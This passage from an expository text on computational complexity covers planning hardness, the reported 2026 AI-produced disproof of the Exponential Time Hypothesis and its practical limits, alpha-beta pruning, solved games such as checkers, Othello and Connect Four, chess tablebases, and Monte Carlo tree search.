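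The difficulty also depends on the rules. If a drawing rule limits chess games to a polynomial number of moves, as a scaled-up version of FIDE's 75-move rule would, the problem is in PSPACE. James Storer showed in 1983 that it is then as hard as any problem in PSPACE. But nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P, so there is no proof that this version requires more than polynomial time. J. M. Robson proved that n × n checkers is EXPTIME-complete, and that Go is too under the simple ko rule, which forbids only the immediate recapture that would restore the previous position.

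### Planning with one agent

Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson introduced STRIPS, a language for describing planning problems, in 1971 to control a robot. A state is a list of facts that are true or false, such as "the door is open". Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. A planning problem consists of a starting state, a set of actions and a goal.

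With n facts there are 2^n states. The shortest plan never visits a state twice, so it has at most 2^n − 1 steps. Some problems need all of them. Take three lamps, A, B and C, all off, with the goal of having all three on. There are three actions:

- If A is off, turn it on.
- If A is on and B is off, turn B on and A off.
- If A and B are on and C is off, turn C on and both A and B off.

If we write 1 for on and 0 for off, with the lamps in the order C, B, A, the states run 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110, 111, which is counting in binary and takes seven steps. Each extra lamp adds one action of the same kind to the problem and roughly doubles the length of the plan, because the agent has to turn on all the earlier lamps, turn on the new one, which switches the others off, and then turn them on again. The description of a problem with 60 lamps fits on a few pages, but at one action per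 second the plan would take about 37 billion years.

In the lamp problem, exactly one action is possible in every state before the goal, so the branching factor is 1. A program can work out the billionth step directly from the binary form of one billion. Writing out the whole plan takes exponential time, but a long plan isn't necessarily hard to find.

Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has any plan is PSPACE-complete. Polynomial memory is enough even when the plan itself would be too long to store. To find out whether state Y is reachable from state X in at most 2^k steps, a program tries every state M as a halfway point. For each M, it checks whether M is reachable from X in at most 2^(k−1) steps and then, reusing the same memory, whether Y is reachable from M in the same number. It splits each half in the same way until only single steps are left. If n true-or-false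 facts describe each state, there are at most about n levels of splitting, so the program stores only about n states at a time.

With ten facts, the midpoint method could make around 10^33 checks, while an ordinary search that remembers the states it has visited has only 1,024 states to go through. The method is useful for classifying the problem but too slow for making plans.

Bylander also looked for restrictions that make planning easier, and found that they have to be severe. If actions never make a fact false, and preconditions only require facts to be true, deciding whether a plan exists is in P. The agent can keep taking every available action until nothing new becomes true, since no action can do any harm. Even then, finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Planning programs use this easy case by ignoring the facts that actions make false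 and using the length of the resulting plan as a heuristic.

Limiting the length of the plan also helps. If the plan may have only polynomially many steps, anyone can check it quickly, so the problem is in NP. Henry Kautz and Bart Selman showed in 1992 how to turn such a problem into a logical formula, with one variable for every fact at every moment and one for every action at every step. Twenty steps have 21 moments, counting the start, so a problem with 50 facts and 30 actions needs 50 × 21 + 30 × 20 = 1,650 variables. Any assignment of true and false that satisfies the formula describes a plan.

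### Planning without seeing everything

Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis (1987) studied planning when actions have uncertain results. Their problems list every state explicitly and give the probability of each outcome. If the agent sees the current state after every step, a program can find the best policy in polynomial time by working backwards from the last step. If the agent gets only partial information about the state, finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete, even when the number of steps is at most the number of states.

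When an agent has only partial clues, its best action can depend on everything it has observed so far. With two possible observations per step, there are about a million histories after twenty steps. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also found that planning with no observations at all is NP-complete. That is probably easier than planning with partial information, because a blind agent needs only one list of actions, while an agent with some information needs a plan for each thing it might observe.

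The result shows that partial observation makes planning harder only if P and PSPACE are different, a condition that summaries often omit. No such assumption is needed for problems described compactly by facts, as in STRIPS, but with uncertain outcomes. With full observation, a program can find in exponential time a plan that is certain to succeed. Jussi Rintanen showed in 2004 that with partial observation it needs doubly exponential time, around 2^(2^n), and the theorem of Hartmanis and Stearns proves that some problems solvable in doubly exponential time cannot be solved in exponential time.

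### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Results about NP and PSPACE leave open how fast the running time would grow. Even if P and NP are different, an NP-complete problem might take only 2^√n steps, which is about a thousand for n = 100. Theorists wanted a more precise assumption, and for almost three decades many of them used one about 3-SAT.

A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with up to three variables or their negations, such as "A or B or not C". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Trying all assignments of n variables takes about 2^n steps. The best methods before October 2026 took roughly 1.31^n steps, so each extra variable multiplied the work by about 1.31 instead of 2.

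Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. It states that there is a constant c > 0 such that no program can solve 3-SAT with n variables in fewer than 2^(cn) steps. The factor per variable might fall from 1.31 to 1.1 or 1.01, but if ETH is true, it could never fall below some limit above 1. ETH therefore implies a lower bound above 1 on the effective branching factor b* for the hardest formulas.

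OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that one of its AI models had disproved ETH. Anthropic released a disproof of its own, also on that Monday according to an AFP interview published in The Standard. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the claimed running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog he shares with Bill Gasarch. For formulas with n variables and any fixed number of variables per clause, it is

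2^(O(n log log n / √log n)),

times a polynomial in the size of the formula. The O hides a constant. As n grows, log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero, so the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n. Theorists write this as 2^(o(n)) and call it subexponential. The factor per variable then falls towards 1, which is what ETH rules out. Both algorithms also count the satisfying assignments, which is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists.

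### How the algorithm saves work

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) explains the core of Anthropic's method, which turns counting into a problem about K tables of numbers. Every pair of tables shares a string of bits, and each table has an entry for every combination of values of the strings it shares with the others. For each setting of all the strings, the program has to multiply one entry from each table, then add up the products over all settings. With S bits in total, the direct method takes about 2^S steps.

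For three tables, this is the same as multiplying matrices, for which fast methods already exist. For more tables, the algorithm uses the requirement that two tables agree on the string they share. It rewrites a group of these requirements as a sum of simpler terms, some with minus signs, chosen so that it can compute each term quickly if it handles the tables in the right order. It then merges groups of tables and repeats the process.

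Each round squares K, the number of tables that the method can handle, and multiplies the exponent per bit by a constant factor, which is 1/√2 in the version Majdoddin analyses. Squaring K doubles log K, so the exponent per bit falls in proportion to 1/√log K. This produces the square root in the running time, and it means that the saving grows extremely slowly.

### What has been checked

Both companies published versions of their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) compared OpenAI's Lean development with its manuscript. The formal version proves a slightly weaker bound, with (log log n)^2 in place of log log n. The exponent is still an ever smaller fraction of n as n grows, so the weaker bound would also refute ETH. But Lean can't check that the formal statement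 describes ordinary 3-SAT and ordinary running time, so people have to read the definitions and any assumptions the proof imports.

OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "raw research data" and says it has asked outside experts to organize groups to understand them. The experts for ETH include Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that the experts will get the academic credit for their write-ups and that OpenAI will seek none for its models. OpenAI chose the experts, but Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the hypothesis and have no obvious reason to want it disproved. Williams had publicly doubted it for years and told AFP that he felt vindicated. Impagliazzo said he would have much preferred a human to find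 the proof and explain the thinking behind it.

Fortnow had not verified the proof himself, but he wrote on 28 October that it was safe to assume ETH was "toast". By then Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof. These proofs are probably better evidence than the announcements, since simplifying an argument requires understanding it. Other theorists have been more careful. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, still writes that the algorithms refute ETH if the reported bounds hold. The disproof is very likely correct, but the organized review had not yet delivered a verdict on 7 November, when a news report was headlined *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026).

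### How large a formula has to be

A subexponential method must eventually beat every method that takes 1.31^n steps, but it may do so only when n, the number of variables, is very large. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the new method would take about 2^(0.97n) steps with a million variables, while the older ones would take about 2^(0.39n). The new method would catch up only at around 2^560 variables.

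The real constants are much worse. Majdoddin calculated the formula size at which the proved bound for Anthropic's algorithm first beats the best earlier methods. For counting solutions when there are as many clauses as variables, it was 2^33,858 clauses. He improved parts of the algorithm and reduced this to about 2^420, or 10^126. A formula that long would not fit in the memory of the observable universe, which Lloyd's most generous estimate puts at 10^120 bits.

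For 3-SAT formulas in general, Majdoddin estimates a crossover at 2^(8.6 billion) variables, a number about 2.6 billion digits long, even after his improvements. The main version of OpenAI's algorithm needs still larger formulas, and below about 2^(10.9 billion) variables it tries every assignment.

These figures come from a single-author preprint written with Anthropic's Claude models, which searched for the proofs and ran the calculations under Majdoddin's direction. Tulsyan independently calculated the same 2^33,858 in a separate note, and the margins are so large that the exact values hardly matter. Majdoddin also argues that better constants won't fix the problem. He proves that no algorithm in a family that includes Anthropic's can gain anything on general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables, in a model that counts only the main term of the running time. OpenAI's algorithm lies outside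 that family, but he found no way to bring its crossover close to a practical size.

### Which lower bounds survive

Hundreds of papers had used ETH to show that other problems are hard. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that about 50 of his own papers might become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's account of a WIRED report. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) argues that most of the results need only a small change.

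Brunner and colleagues propose going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. They prove that SH holds exactly when, for every fixed ε > 0, no program can solve 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps. SH allows a running time of 2^(n/100) or 2^(n/log n), but not 2^(n^0.99). The new algorithms reduce the exponent by a factor smaller than any fixed power of n, so they are consistent with SH.

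Lower bounds carry over through reductions. Suppose a program can turn any 3-SAT formula of size s into a map-colouring problem of size s^2. If some method solved colouring problems of size L in 2^(L^0.49) steps, it would solve the formula in 2^(s^0.98) steps, which would contradict SH. In general, a reduction with output of size s^b rules out running times of 2^(L^(1/b − ε)). The table gives some of the results that Brunner and colleagues list.

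| Problem | Excluded under ETH | Excluded under SH |
|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT with n variables | 2^(o(n)) | 2^(n^(1−ε)) |
| Largest set of points in a network with no two linked | 2^(o(n)) | 2^(n^(1−ε)) |
| Round trip through every point of a network drawn without crossings | 2^(o(√n)) | 2^(n^(1/2−ε)) |
| Shortest tour of n points in the plane | 2^(o(√n)) | 2^(n^(1/2−ε)) |
| Mapping one network onto another while keeping its links | 2^(o(n log n)) | 2^(n^(1−ε)) |

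The last row shows that SH, unlike ETH, can't distinguish n from n log n in an exponent. Stefan Szeider has proposed a separate hypothesis to recover some of the finer results that this loses. Molter recovers others by assuming that no program can find k mutually linked points in a network of n points in time F(k) × n^c, where F is any computable function and c is a constant that doesn't depend on k.

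Some lower bounds that relied on ETH have turned out to be false, though others may still hold. Cluster Editing is the problem of adding or deleting at most k links to divide a network into separate, fully linked groups. ETH implied that no algorithm could solve it in time subexponential in k. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) proves that any algorithm for 3-SAT can be turned into one for Cluster Editing, with a running time that depends on that of the 3-SAT algorithm. A stronger version of ETH, which theorists had used to derive lower bounds for problems already in P, also fails.

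For other problems, the best known methods still take exponential time. Fortnow notes on the blog *Computational Complexity* that the best methods take about 2^(n/2) steps for Subset Sum (choosing numbers from a list that add up to a target) and about 2^n for the general travelling salesman problem. A program can translate these problems into 3-SAT, but the formulas have so many more variables that the saving disappears. Gaspers (2026), in *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times*, gives the fastest known method for finding the smallest connected set of points that is linked to every other point in a network, and it takes about 1.7^n steps.

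The same difficulty affects planning. Choosing one of thirty actions at each of twenty steps gives 30^20, or about 2^98, possible sequences, while the corresponding formula has 1,650 variables. A method whose running time is subexponential in the number of variables could easily be slower than trying all the sequences.

The theorems on chess and planning do not depend on ETH. The result for n × n chess rests on the proof that P and EXPTIME are different. Neither Bylander's theorem nor the belief that PSPACE is larger than P relies on ETH.

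SH is also only a conjecture. Impagliazzo told AFP that improvements and generalizations usually follow a first breakthrough, and Brunner and colleagues already discuss weaker hypotheses to use if SH fails. Majdoddin offers some evidence for SH by proving that one restricted type of algorithm, built from the same kind of merging steps, cannot reach 2^(n^(1−c)) for any fixed c > 0, though a different type of algorithm still might.

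### Fixed boards, typical cases and good-enough answers

Complexity theory's results about chess don't strictly apply to the ordinary game. The 8 × 8 board has a finite number of positions, so a program with a complete table could answer any question about them in a fixed amount of time. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's theorem describes what happens as boards grow without limit, and it doesn't give the size at which exponential growth becomes a practical problem. Likewise, the better growth rate of the subexponential algorithms for 3-SAT makes no difference at any size that could exist. Robson's theorem covers checkers on large boards, but Jonathan Schaeffer's team solved the 8 × 8 game in 2007.

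The theorems also cover arbitrary positions, including ones that would not arise in sensible play. In the board game Hex, two players try to connect opposite sides of an n × n board. John Nash proved around 1949 that the first player can win from an empty board of any size, using an argument much like Shannon's for chess with passing. Stefan Reisch proved in 1981 that deciding who wins from an arbitrary Hex position is PSPACE-complete. The worst positions can therefore be very hard to judge, even though we know who wins from the empty board.

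Typical cases may be much easier than the worst ones. Commercial programs that solve logical formulas routinely handle hundreds of thousands of variables, because formulas that come from circuit designs or schedules have structure that the programs can use. Even random formulas are often easy. David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque found in 1992 that random 3-SAT formulas are hardest at around 4.3 clauses per variable. Almost any search finds a solution when there are far fewer clauses, and soon runs into contradictions when there are far more.

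Finding the best plan can also be much harder than finding a decent one. In the blocks world, a standard test problem, an agent rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. Naresh Gupta and Dana Nau showed in 1992 that finding the shortest plan is NP-hard. But the agent can put every misplaced block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. This moves each misplaced block at most twice, and any plan must move it at least once, so this plan is never more than twice as long as the shortest one.

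Some problems don't allow even this. In a 3-SAT formula whose clauses each have three different variables, setting every variable by a coin toss satisfies seven-eighths of the clauses on average, because only one of the eight settings of a clause's variables makes it false. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time program can guarantee to satisfy any fixed fraction of the clauses above seven-eighths, even when all of them can be satisfied at once.

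## Exact shortcuts, and the games they have solved

A street grid 20 blocks wide and 20 blocks deep has 137,846,528,820 shortest routes from one corner to the opposite one. Each goes 20 blocks east and 20 blocks south, in a different order. Suppose some blocks take longer to walk than others, and a walker wants the quickest of these routes. Adding up the times for every route, at one route per second, would take about 4,400 years. With a pencil and a map, the walker could find the answer in an afternoon, because the grid has only 21 × 21 = 441 crossings.

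The method is called dynamic programming. The walker starts at the destination and works backwards, writing at each crossing the shortest time from there to the end. Along the south and east edges there is only one way to go. Everywhere else there are two, and the walker compares them. If the next crossing to the east is marked 12 minutes and the block leading to it takes 2, going east takes 14. If the crossing to the south is marked 9 and its block takes 6, going south takes 15. The walker writes down 14 and draws an arrow pointing east. The whole grid takes at most 840 additions, one per block, and 400 comparisons, and the arrows then mark the quickest route.

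This works because routes that meet at the same crossing have the same choices ahead of them. About 34 billion complete routes pass through the middle of the grid, since there are 184,756 ways to reach it and 184,756 ways to go on from there. But the time the rest of the walk takes doesn't depend on how the walker got there, so the best way onward is the same for every arrival. Richard Bellman, the mathematician who developed dynamic programming in the 1950s, called this the principle of optimality. As *Chess AI* quotes it, whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for the state it led to.

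Doubling the grid to 40 × 40 raises the number of routes to about 10^23 but the number of crossings only to 1,681. Dynamic programming removes the explosion only when the number of states is small, as it is here. If the walker instead has 20 errands to run in any order, the remaining time depends on which errands are left as well as on where the walker is. Each state is then a set of finished errands plus the latest one, which gives 20 × 2^19, or about 10.5 million, states. That is far fewer than the 2.4 × 10^18 orderings, but each extra errand still more than doubles the number of states.

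### Skipping moves that can't matter

In a two-player game, a program can also leave out much of the tree without any risk to the answer. The standard method, alpha-beta pruning, always gives the same value as full minimax. Suppose Max has three moves and Min has three replies to each, leading to these scores for Max:

- After move A: 5, 6 and 8.
- After move B: 3, 7 and 9.
- After move C: 1, 4 and 12.

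The program examines all three replies to A. Min would choose the 5, so Max can count on at least 5. The first reply to B is worth 3. Since Min could choose that reply, B is worth at most 3, and the program skips the other two. The first reply to C is worth 1, so it skips the rest of C as well. It has examined five of the nine end points. The 12 was among those it skipped, but Min would not have allowed Max to reach it.

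In a deeper tree, the program tracks two numbers. Alpha is the score Max can already guarantee, and beta is the score Min can already hold Max to. When alpha reaches beta, competent players would never enter the current position, so the program stops searching it.

Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore analysed the method in 1975. For a tree with b options at every step and depth d, they showed that the smallest possible number of end points is

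b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1,

where the brackets mean rounding d/2 up and down. The formula comes from what a proof has to contain. To show that Max can get at least 5, the program needs one good move wherever Max is to play, together with every reply by Min. To show that Max can't get more than 5, it needs every move by Max but only one good reply to each. Each side's choices multiply over only about half the plies. The two halves of the proof share one end point, the one that both sides reach with their best moves, so the formula subtracts 1. In the example this gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5.

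With 35 options per move and four plies, the minimum is 2,449 end points instead of 1,500,625. At eight plies, it is about 3 million instead of 2.25 trillion. Quantum search offers roughly the same saving. The growth is still exponential, because every two extra plies multiply the work by 35. For Shannon's 10^120 games, the minimum would be about 2 × 10^60.

### Why the order of moves matters

An ordinary computer gets this saving only if it examines good moves first. If the program in the example examines C, then B, then A, and takes the replies to each from highest score to lowest, it has to examine all nine end points. Researchers in the 1970s simulated trees with random scores and found that the work grew by a factor of about b^0.72 per ply, or about 13 when b is 35.

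Perfect ordering would require already knowing the best moves, which the search is meant to find, so programs guess. They can sort moves by the evaluation function or first try moves that worked in similar positions. They also deepen the search one ply at a time, starting each round with the best move from the previous round.

These guesses turn out to be good. Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994), in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, tested tournament programs for chess, checkers and Othello on 20 positions each. At points in the tree where a single strong move was enough to end the search, the first move tried was strong enough more than 90 percent of the time when the program was searching far below that point. Near the bottom of the tree, where the programs do most of their work, the figure was about 90 percent for chess and checkers and 75 percent for Othello. Earlier reports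 on several chess programs had found that their trees were between 1.2 and 2.2 times the minimum size.

A wrong guess here slows the search but never changes the answer. Plaat and colleagues also found that a search could beat the usual minimum in practice, because real trees are uneven. When two moves both refute a line, the one that begins a series of checks may need a much smaller tree, because checks leave the opponent few replies.

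### Remembering positions and working backwards

Alpha-beta pruning by itself searches a position again each time a different order of moves, called a transposition, leads to it. To avoid this, programs keep a transposition table, which records positions they have already searched, with the result, the depth of the search and the best move. If the program meets a recorded position again and the earlier search was deep enough, it reuses the result.

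Plaat and colleagues found that this made the smallest possible tree about four times smaller for a nine-ply search in chess and nine times smaller for a 15-ply search in checkers. It helped less in Othello, where a move can flip discs across the board, so changing the order of moves usually changes the position. The gain also depends on memory, since a full table has to overwrite old entries.

Retrograde analysis starts from finished games and works backwards, filling in a table of positions. Bellman (1964), in *On the Application of Dynamic Programming to the Determination of Optimal Play*, proposed this for chess endgames with kings and pawns, and thought it would very probably work for all of checkers. Solving checkers took another 43 years and also required forward search.

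Connect Four can be solved by working backwards from the end of the game. Two players drop discs into seven columns of six spaces, each trying to get four in a row, and there are about 4.5 trillion positions. Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*, computed whether each one is a win, a draw or a loss. His program processed whole sets of positions at once, storing each set as a diagram of yes-or-no questions about the board and keeping only one copy of any part that several branches shared. The work took 47 hours on one processor core with 128 gigabytes of memory, and the finished table is 89.6 gigabytes, or about 50 positions per byte. The first player wins by starting in the centre, and the best defence delays the loss until the 41st disc.

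James Allen and Victor Allis had each worked out in 1988 which player wins Connect Four, but people had thought a complete table of its positions infeasible. Size is still a problem, because adding one row to the board would raise the number of positions to 1.6 × 10^14, about 36 times as many.

### Weak and strong solutions

A strong solution, such as Böck's, gives the result of every position reachable from the start. A weak solution gives the result of the starting position and a strategy for each side that guarantees it. An ultra-weak solution gives only the starting position's result, as Nash's argument does for Hex.

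The difference between weak and strong solutions matters when a player makes a mistake. A program with a weak solution of a drawn game will never lose from the starting position. But if its opponent blunders, a weak solution need not include the winning moves, as a strong solution would, so the program may only draw.

Weak solutions take much less computation than strong ones because they can leave out positions that the winning or drawing strategy avoids. *Semi-Strongly solved* (Takizawa, 2024) proposed a compromise that covers every position reachable when at least one player always plays the best move. A program with such a solution would exploit every mistake its opponent made. For Connect Four, the proof of the semi-strong solution was 9,074 times smaller than a strong solution. Takizawa also found a semi-strong solution for Othello on a 6 × 6 board, but his attempt to list every reachable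 position ran out of storage after more than 4 trillion.

### Checkers

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved in *Checkers Is Solved* that perfect play leads to a draw. They began in 1989 and worked both forward from the starting position and backward from the end of the game.

The team that solved checkers worked backward from the end of the game, computing the result of every position with one piece, then two, and so on up to ten. They compressed the 39 trillion results into 237 gigabytes. The positions with up to eight pieces took from 1989 to 1996 to compute. When the team restarted the project in 2001, newer computers repeated that work in a month.

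A second program built the proof forward from the starting position. It used proof-number search, which estimates the smallest number of positions that still have to be settled to prove a result, and works next on the line where that number is lowest. Checkers players must capture when they can, so play soon reached ten pieces, where the table supplied the answer. The program first built an outline of the proof by assuming that positions with a large estimated advantage were wins. It then repeatedly raised the advantage required until no result depended on an estimate.

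The forward search examined about 10^14 positions, or one in five million of the game's positions. Tournament checkers has roughly 300 three-move openings, but 19 were enough for the proof, because many openings lead to the same positions and alpha-beta pruning eliminates others. The project used more than 200 processors at its peak in 1992 and about 50 computers in its last year.

Neither the table nor the search would have been enough by itself. The team estimated that a table of every position would take about 10^18 bytes even with excellent compression. Without a table, a search with perfect alpha-beta pruning would have had to examine about 10^21 positions, even on assumptions the team called unreasonably optimistic. Combining the two reduced that number by a factor of about ten million.

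Nobody can read the whole proof that checkers is a draw, and Schaeffer told the journalist Kenneth Chang that it was a computational proof, not a formal mathematical one. The computers miscopied a bit every few months, and the team had to restart from that point each time. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that one undetected error deep in the tree would almost certainly not change the final result. That is convincing for random errors, but a mistake in the program could affect millions of positions in the same way. The independent checks of parts of the computation are better protection against such a mistake, and the result also matches the draw that grandmasters had expected for decades.

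### Othello

Othello has about 10^28 positions, 20 million times as many as checkers. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) found that perfect play again leads to a draw. Takizawa listed the 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares, treating mirror images and rotations as the same, and had Edax, a strong Othello program, estimate the score of each. He then selected 2,587 that would be enough to prove a draw if all their estimates were right. Checking those estimates required solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares. When a result contradicted an estimate, his program worked out which further positions the proof needed and solved those too.

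Edax searched about 1.5 × 10^18 positions. Even if it never visited the same one twice, it covered only about one in 6.6 billion of the game's possible positions. Takizawa used a company supercomputer and measured Edax's speed at 12 million positions per second per gigahertz per core. At that speed, a single 3-gigahertz core would need around 1,300 years to complete the search.

Much of the work went into positions where one side already seemed clearly ahead. A player would trust Edax's estimate in such a position, but an estimate isn't enough for a proof, and Edax's were sometimes badly wrong in positions that hardly ever arise in real games. Takizawa concluded that a search without the lopsided positions would not give even an approximate solution.

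He also concedes that his result only just counts as a weak solution. His perfect player looks up the first part of the game in a table and then uses Edax to calculate the rest, which can take a long time in close positions. As with checkers, accepting the result means trusting the computation, but he has published the code and raw results so others can recheck them.

### Chess endgames

In chess, retrograde analysis has produced endgame tablebases, which give the result of every position with a small number of pieces, counting kings and pawns. The Lomonosov tablebase, computed on a supercomputer in 2012, covered up to seven pieces and took up 140 terabytes. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed a free version in 2018, as revoof reported in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, and compressed it to about 18 terabytes.

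There are about 4.2 × 10^14 chess positions with seven pieces, and the endgame tables give the exact result of every one under perfect play. In one of them, forcing checkmate takes 549 moves, ignoring the fifty-move rule. A heuristic probably would not have found that win, because there is no apparent progress for hundreds of moves.

With eight pieces, the number of positions rises about ninetyfold, to 3.8 × 10^16. Pawns add to the difficulty because they can become queens, rooks, bishops or knights, so a table for one combination of pieces relies on tables for others. To solve the endings with a rook and three pawns against a rook and one pawn, a program first needs the results of 175 other eight-piece endings.

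Lichess' *Op1* describes how Marc Bourzutschky got around this by considering only positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote until one side makes a capture, which leaves a seven-piece position that is already solved. If another pawn promotes, the facing pair remains, so the position stays in the group. The group can therefore be solved without the rest of the eight-piece tables.

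Lichess, a free chess site, put these tables online in 2025. They hold about 5 × 10^14 positions, which is only 1.3 percent of the eight-piece total, but they cover roughly half of the eight-piece endings that occur in practical games. This is because a game starts with eight pairs of facing pawns, and at least one pair usually survives. The files take up about 69 terabytes, and the developers sent them across the Atlantic on three hard drives. With the same storage per position, a complete set of eight-piece tables would need about 76 times as much space. Lichess does not expect a complete set in the foreseeable future.

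### How much of each game a proof needed

| Game | Positions | Positions examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 4.5 × 10^12 | All | Strong solution: first player wins |
| Checkers | 5 × 10^20 | About 10^14 in the forward search, plus a table of 3.9 × 10^13 | Weak solution: draw |
| Othello | About 10^28 | 1.5 × 10^18 | Weak solution: draw |
| Chess, seven pieces | 4.2 × 10^14 | All | Every position solved |
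| Chess, eight pieces | 3.8 × 10^16 | 5 × 10^14 | Partial tables |

Programs have proved the result of perfect play in checkers and Othello while ignoring nearly all of the positions. If N is the number of positions in the game, the forward search for checkers examined about N^0.68 positions, and the search for Othello about N^0.65. If the same exponents held for chess, which has about 10^44.7 legal positions, a proof would require searching around 10^29 to 10^30 positions. At 10^18 positions per second, that would take thousands to tens of thousands of years.

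Two games are a weak basis for such an estimate, however, and both are easier to finish than chess. Checkers averages only about three moves per position, and its forced captures quickly reduce the 24 starting pieces to the 10 or fewer covered by its endgame table. In Othello every move fills a square, so a game lasts at most 60 moves. Chess players have about 35 moves per position and can avoid captures for a long time. A proof would have to get from 32 pieces down to seven or eight, and the complete seven-piece tables cover only about one legal position in 10^30.

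If chess is a draw, as most experts believe, a weak solution also has to include a drawing strategy for each side. Schaeffer and colleagues expected chess to remain unsolved for a long time without some new technology. Takizawa suggests that chess might be the next great game to be solved, but thinks this may take a theoretical breakthrough as well as faster computers. Even without a proof, chess engines play far better than any human, largely because they can stop searching a line of play that merely looks bad.

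## Approximate search: what chess and Go engines show

A chess engine that has to move within a minute can't follow most lines to the end of the game. It stops at some depth, as Shannon proposed, and scores the positions there with an evaluation function, so the quality of its move depends on how accurate those scores are. Even a good evaluation function can't prevent a failure called the horizon effect. Suppose an engine searches eight plies ahead and finds that it will lose its trapped bishop on the sixth. If it first gives away two pawns with moves that the opponent has to answer, it can delay that loss to the tenth ply, beyond the search's reach. The engine then gives up the pawns and loses the bishop anyway.

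Searching every line to the same depth also wastes most of the work on bad moves. Modern engines therefore sort the moves, search the first few to full depth and the rest less deeply, and search one of the rest again only if it turns out better than expected. Suppose there are 35 moves, and the engine searches three normally and the other 32 three plies less deeply. If W(d) is the work for a search of depth d, then, ignoring repeat searches, W(d) = 3W(d − 1) + 32W(d − 4), and the work grows by a factor of about 3.7 per ply instead of 35. Alpha-beta pruning brings the effective branching factor of a modern engine down further, to around 2.

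Another shortcut lets the opponent move twice in a row. If the engine's position is still very good, a real move would almost certainly have kept it good, so the engine abandons the line. The guess fails in positions where passing would be better than any legal move. Unlike alpha-beta pruning, these shortcuts occasionally change the result of a search.

Stockfish, a leading free engine, combines this kind of selective search with a small neural network (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023, *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero*). The network has only four layers and runs quickly on an ordinary processor, which leaves time to examine more positions.

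### Monte Carlo tree search

Selective search worked much less well in Go, because nobody could write a good evaluation function for it. A stone's value depends on the stones around it, and sometimes on stones across the board, whereas a rook in chess has a fixed value. In 2006 Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which estimated the value of a position by playing random moves from it to the end of the game many times and averaging the results. It expanded the search tree most along the moves that had the best results so far.

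DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, added neural networks to this method. Its successor AlphaZero dropped the random games. For a given position, AlphaZero's network outputs a probability for each legal move, which is an estimate of how likely the search is to choose it. It also outputs a value for the position, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

The search repeats one cycle, called a simulation, hundreds or thousands of times. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, gives the rule by which the program picks a path down the tree. In each position, it takes the move with the highest Q + U, where

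U = c × P × √(total visits to all moves) / (1 + N).

Q is the average value of the positions the program has reached through that move, P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the program has tried it, and c is a constant. A move with a high P and a low N gets a large U. As the program tries the move more often, U shrinks and the choice depends mostly on Q.

Suppose c is 1 and the program has run 16 simulations from the current position.

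| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.3 | 6 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 |

The next simulation goes as follows:

- The program picks B. It applies the same rule to the opponent's replies, with the values seen from the opponent's side, and continues down until it reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree.
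- It adds that position and runs the network on it once. Say the value comes out at −0.15 for the player who chose B.
- It passes the value back up the path. B now has seven visits, and its average falls from 0.20 to (6 × 0.20 − 0.15) / 7 = 0.15.

B's total is now about 0.30 and A's about 0.35, so the next simulation starts with A. When the time is up, the program plays the move with the most visits. That is safer than playing the one with the highest average, because that average may rest on two or three lucky evaluations.

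The same search also trains the network. AlphaZero starts with a random network and plays against itself. The search usually chooses better moves than the network alone, so training adjusts the network's probabilities towards the search's visit counts. It also adjusts the network's values towards the results of the games. The improved network then makes the next searches better. Joshi puts AlphaZero's training at 44 million games and its cost at tens of millions of dollars.

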